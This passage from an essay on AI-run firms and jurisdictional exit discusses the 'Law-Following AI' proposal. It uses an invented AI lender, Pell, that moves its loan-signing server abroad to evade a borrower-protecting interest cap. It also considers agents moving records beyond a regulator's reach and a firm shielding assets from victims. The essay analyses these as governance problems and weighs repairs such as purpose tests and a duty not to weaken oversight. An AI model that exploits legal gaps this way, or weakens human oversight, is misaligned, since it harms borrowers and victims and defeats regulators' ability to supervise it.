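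| Harm | Patients lose care, but probably have no claim on her | Jobs lost, but no debts unpaid | Small and indirect: other taxpayers pay more | Broken: victims may go unpaid |
| Universalisation | Kept | Kept | Broken, if it counts on others to pay | Broken: claims for damages would become worthless |
| Complicity | None | None | Weak, unless it helped to write the lax rule | Possible, if the new state knowingly shields it |

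The nurse is the most debatable case because her patients may suffer more from her departure than anyone does from the software company's. But they need nursing from their health system rather than from her in particular, and she bears the burden if she has to stay.

The chemical company's move will often be unlawful as well. Many countries let courts reverse a transfer that a debtor makes to defeat its creditors. The lawful version usually happens earlier, when the firm suspects that claims are coming and the victims do not. An AI-run firm may be especially good at predicting claims. If its software predicted them and moved the money without any human reading the prediction, the victims would lose the same compensation, but it would be hard to say whom to blame.

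### Who has a right to leave

Sharp bases the right to emigrate on three interests. The first two are being able to escape a state that threatens one's basic rights and being free to pursue one's relationships and plans. Neither fully explains why Norway, a large and safe country, would wrong its citizens by forbidding them to leave. Sharp therefore adds an interest in equality, since people who can leave are less subordinate to those who rule them.

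A company cannot suffer persecution, miss its family or be anyone's social inferior, but the people behind it can. When they do, the company's ability to move can matter a great deal to them. In 2014 Galina Timchenko started the news outlet Meduza in Latvia after the owner of a Russian news site dismissed her as its editor. A Russian rule against registering companies abroad would have wronged her and her colleagues, whatever rights companies have.

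Most charter moves protect much weaker interests, such as a shareholder's wish for a higher return. Shareholders can usually satisfy that wish by selling their shares, and they remain free to emigrate. An ownerless AI-run entity may not even have shareholders whose interests a move would protect. If it keeps a public archive that a government wants to destroy, the archive's readers have a serious interest in letting it move. If it trades only to keep its own software running, and the software has no interests of its own, a ban on leaving may wrong nobody.

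Leaving may still be permissible for such an entity. Sharp describes the right to emigrate as a claim right, meaning that others have a duty not to interfere, but an act can be permissible without that protection. For example, a shopper wrongs no one by taking the last loaf on the shelf, though no one has a duty to keep it for her. Because of this difference, the state needs a very strong reason to keep a nurse in the country, but only a fairly ordinary one, such as unpaid claims, to make a company post a guarantee before it leaves.

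### The best case on each side

Defenders of lawful exit can point out that the state a firm leaves also writes the rules for leaving. It can tax gains, demand security for debts or require notice. A firm that meets these requirements can reasonably assume that it owes nothing more. Only scrupulous firms would act on a vague further obligation, and nobody could say when they had met it. Exit also protects people from bad governments, which it could not do if firms needed the approval of the government they were leaving.

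Critics can answer that a firm which keeps its customers has not really left, because it sheds its obligations while keeping the benefits that gave rise to them. The state's permission to leave may not amount to forgiveness of those obligations. A government may have given up an exit charge because a treaty required it to, or because it feared that firms would stop coming. It also cannot waive the claims of people in other countries, who had no vote on its law.

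A firm wrongs others, as the critics argue, when it moves its address to escape a tax or safeguard on which it still depends, or when it leaves its victims unpaid. Most founders who choose a foreign charter for its company law wrong no one, as the defenders argue, because investors and lenders can see the charter and decline to deal with the firm. Halyard's German customers would have no complaint if it moved to a registry with faster filings, but they would if it moved so that nobody could collect compensation after its software lost their accounts.

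## Does a duty to obey the law bind an AI that can choose which law applies?

A duty to obey the law binds an AI that can choose which law applies, but the AI can reduce what the duty requires by moving. An AI built never to break the applicable law must respect an interest-rate cap while the cap covers its loans, but it may arrange its business so that the cap no longer covers them.

### Law-following AI

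In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves their principal, the person they act for. In one of their scenarios, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and the agents hack the rival's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Law-following agents would refuse the order. Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them rights or legal personhood.

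One reason for the proposal is that a human employee has a duty to refuse an illegal order and may fear prison, while an AI agent has no such fear. Lawsuits after the event often fail too, because governments have immunity and companies can keep their assets out of reach. The other main reason is that an AI system needs some set of values to follow when it overrides its user, and O'Keefe and colleagues think laws made by elected legislatures have a better claim than the moral views of a few developers. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that law comes from a small set of recognised sources, is usually more precise than moral principles, and has courts to settle disputes about its meaning.

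O'Keefe and colleagues do not want AI agents to obey every law. An earlier post, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, referred only to "some defined set" of human rules. The 2025 article gives priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and leaves the rest of the list open. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that an agent may sometimes run a legal risk, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. The case for requiring obedience is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and they are unsure when to require the same of private firms. A cap on interest rates might therefore fall outside the duty, although in New York charging more than 25 percent a year can be a crime.

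The article gives little guidance on conflicts between legal systems. For simplicity, it assumes that its scenarios fall entirely within US jurisdiction, and none of its ten research questions is about which country's law an agent should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an AI system will have to determine which jurisdiction's rules apply to each decision. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), the system must also distinguish which court can hear a case from which country's law governs it. A system that can do both well can also tell which facts it would have to change to get a different answer.

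### How relocation satisfies the duty

A duty to obey the law bars an agent from any act that the applicable law forbids. Which law applies depends on connecting factors, such as where the agent signs a contract. Changing one of those factors is a separate act, and the duty rules it out only if some applicable law forbids the change.

Suppose an AI-run company called Pell lends to people in Arden, an invented country that caps interest on loans made there at 20 percent a year. Pell's owner, who has told it to maximise profit within the law, lives in Brill, which caps interest on loans made there at 10 percent. Maro, the invented hold-out state, has no cap. On $1 million of one-year loans made in Arden, Pell can charge $200,000 in interest. If it signs the same loans on a server in Maro at 60 percent, it can charge the same borrowers $600,000. If moving costs $20,000 and extra defaults cost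 $150,000, Pell still makes $230,000 more than it would under Arden's cap, and it breaks no law.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique of the proposal, describes it as making legal compliance a "superordinate" objective. But ranking the law above the owner's instructions does not help Pell's borrowers, because after the move the instructions no longer conflict with the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to be consumers of law as well as its subjects, using contracts and courts to pursue their goals, as Pell does with Maro's law.

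American banks have used the same gap. In *Marquette* (1978) the US Supreme Court held that a national bank may charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allows. A Nebraska bank could therefore charge Minnesotans up to 18 percent, despite Minnesota's 12 percent cap. South Dakota then abolished its cap, and in 1981 Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York.

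For companies in general, a duty to obey the law does not ordinarily prevent a choice of which law applies. O'Keefe and colleagues cite companies as artificial actors that the law already designs to be law-abiding, because states charter them only for lawful purposes and directors breach their duties if they intentionally make a company break the law. But a director who proposes moving the company to a more lenient state does not ordinarily breach any duty.

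### Five repairs

A legislature or developer could close the gap by telling the agent which law to follow, whether or not a court would apply it.

| Law Pell must follow | What it forbids | Legitimate conduct it also blocks | If the law is unjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each act occurs | Charging over 20 percent on loans signed in Arden | Very little | Pell can act from elsewhere |
| Where affected people live | Charging Arden residents over 20 percent from anywhere | A 30 percent loan to an Arden resident who works in Maro and borrows there | Pell must apply it even from abroad |
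| Of the principal's home | Charging anyone over 10 percent | 15 percent loans that Arden allows | It follows the principal everywhere |
| The strictest of these | Charging anyone over 10 percent | The same loans, and anything else that one of the countries bans | The most repressive country sets the rule |
| The purpose behind the rule | Moving to Maro to charge Arden's borrowers more | New products that look like avoidance | Pell closes gaps through which people could escape it |

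Under the first repair, Pell can't escape the cap by moving only its charter, but it can by moving the server that signs the loans. It is also hard to say where Pell's act occurs, because the server is in Maro while the borrower and the money are in Arden. If the act occurs where the money arrives, the first repair becomes almost the same as the second.

A rule based on where people live suits an interest cap well, because the cap protects borrowers and few of them would move abroad to borrow at a higher rate. EU law already does something similar for many consumer contracts. A trader who targets consumers in a country cannot use a clause choosing foreign law to remove that country's mandatory protections. But deciding who counts as affected is difficult, because a loan to a bakery also affects rival bakers and people who buy bread. The rule would also extend the reach of bad laws. If Arden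 barred women from borrowing without a husband's consent, Pell could no longer lend from Maro to women in Arden who lacked that consent.

If an AI agent must follow the law of its principal's home jurisdiction, the agent cannot change which law applies by moving, but the principal still can. The rule also doesn't work for an entity with no owner, because it has no principal whose home could be used. Arbel and colleagues propose requiring every AI-run company to have identified human owners, which would at least establish whose home jurisdiction determines the law.

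Under the strictest-law rule, Pell gains nothing by adding a tie to Maro, since another country's law can lower Pell's cap but not raise it. Pell can still gain by dropping a tie. If its owner leaves Brill, the cap rises from 10 to 20 percent, though it cannot go higher while the borrowers live in Arden. Sometimes there is no strictest law, for example when one country requires lenders to share borrowers' records and another forbids it.

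Pell gets the most sensible results by following the rule's purpose. It could then move its servers to Maro for cheap electricity, as long as it kept charging Arden's borrowers no more than 20 percent. But people may disagree about the purpose of a cap, which might be to protect borrowers, shield local banks from competition or express a religious objection to interest. And when a rule's purpose is unjust, following it is worse than obeying the rule literally. If the law on women's borrowing did not mention companies, literal obedience would let Pell lend to a company that a woman owned, but serving the law's purpose would require it to refuse.

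### Anti-avoidance rules

Courts have applied purpose tests to tax for about ninety years. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm, and she wanted to sell those shares. If her company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In September 1928 she instead formed a Delaware company called Averill, had her company transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it six days after forming it, so that the shares passed to her. She sold them for $133,333. The tax statute exempted transfers made in a corporate reorganisation, so she reported only a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate.

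In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court agreed that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by lawful means and that Averill had been a validly formed company. But it ruled against Gregory because what she had done, apart from the tax motive, was not "the thing which the statute intended". Congress had meant the exemption for companies that were reorganising a business, and Averill had no business. American courts developed this reasoning into the business-purpose test, which requires a purpose besides tax and is now in section 7701(o) of the tax code. The EU's test for wholly artificial arrangements has a similar function.

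Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 applies to abusive arrangements that had a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. A court considers whether the result fits the policy of the tax provisions, whether the steps were contrived, and whether the plan exploited a shortcoming in the law. The tax authority must first put its case to an independent panel, and it has the burden of proof. A taxpayer who loses can owe a penalty of 60 percent of the advantage, on top of the tax.

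Critics complain that nobody can know in advance what such a rule forbids. Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose 2011 review led to the British rule, rejected a broader one because it would make ordinary tax planning uncertain. In 2005 Canada's Supreme Court addressed this problem by giving taxpayers the benefit of the doubt where abuse is unclear. Uncertainty could do more damage with AI agents, since thousands of firms might run the same model. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every law-following AI at once, and a vague standard would leave more for that judge to decide.

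Pell's move would probably fail a test like Britain's, because the loans would change only in price and place of signing. But an anti-avoidance rule normally protects only the taxes of the country that made it, and officials and courts apply it after the move has happened. Pell would have to apply the test to itself before moving, on behalf of the country it was leaving.

### Judging its own purpose

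O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could often infer what an AI agent intends. On one common view, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about. Evidence of it could include the agent's instructions, its training, and the reasoning that many models write before they act. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Pell could also test its motive by recalculating its plan as if Arden had no cap. If Maro's cheaper electricity would save $5,000, a move that costs $20,000 makes sense only because of the cap. If it would save $30,000, Pell would have moved anyway. But Pell could pass this test by looking for a lenient state that also had cheap electricity. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a similar worry about telling a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalisation.

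It is probably better to judge the move without considering the agent's inner state. Under Australian tax law, a court decides an arrangement's purpose from eight listed matters, including its timing, form and financial results, regardless of what the taxpayer privately thought. For some crimes, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking whether a reasonable person with the agent's information would have expected the harm. A reasonable person with Pell's information would clearly expect the move to defeat Arden's cap.

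The paper also considers having the agent predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Pell would need a further restriction, because it can lawfully choose a court in Maro that has no interest in Arden's cap.

### A duty not to weaken oversight

A principal could instead tell the agent not to make itself harder to supervise. Pell would then have to ask its owner before moving records beyond the reach of Arden's regulator, even if every law allowed the move. This duty comes from the principal's instructions, so it applies even where no legislature has acted. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a related instruction not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI.

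The objection to this instruction is that it is vague. Almost any change in a company's structure makes the company easier for one authority to monitor and harder for another. Encrypting customers' files protects them from thieves but also hinders the police. An agent that hosts an exiled newspaper would have to decide whether the government that banned the paper counts as legitimate oversight. A narrower instruction, such as to give regulators 60 days' notice of a move and keep copies of the records where they can inspect them, would be easier to check. Neither instruction restrains a principal who wants to escape oversight, because the principal can withdraw it.

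### The case for the simple rule

Defenders of the simple rule can say that these repairs lose much of what made law attractive. An auditor can compare Pell's rates with the cap in the applicable law, but would have to argue about the cap's purpose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that written law must take a form that AI agents can follow, which favours rules over broad standards. A developer that requires its agents to follow the strictest law or a law's purpose is also making a choice that voters in Arden and Maro never made. Lawfully leaving a jurisdiction is often morally innocent as well, so a broad ban would stop many harmless moves.

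The simple rule depends on legislatures to fix the gaps, and they are slow. Pell could move in a day, while a new statute might take Arden two years. As Kolt notes, legislators did not have actors like this in mind.

The simple rule still seems the best basis for a general duty, with notice before a move and the residence rule for laws that protect consumers. A test of purpose would be more useful for prompting the agent to stop and ask a human than as a ban it enforces on itself. Arden can also solve much of the problem by extending its cap to every loan made to its residents. A law-following Pell would then have to obey the cap even when operating from Maro, without anyone in Arden having to find or sue it.
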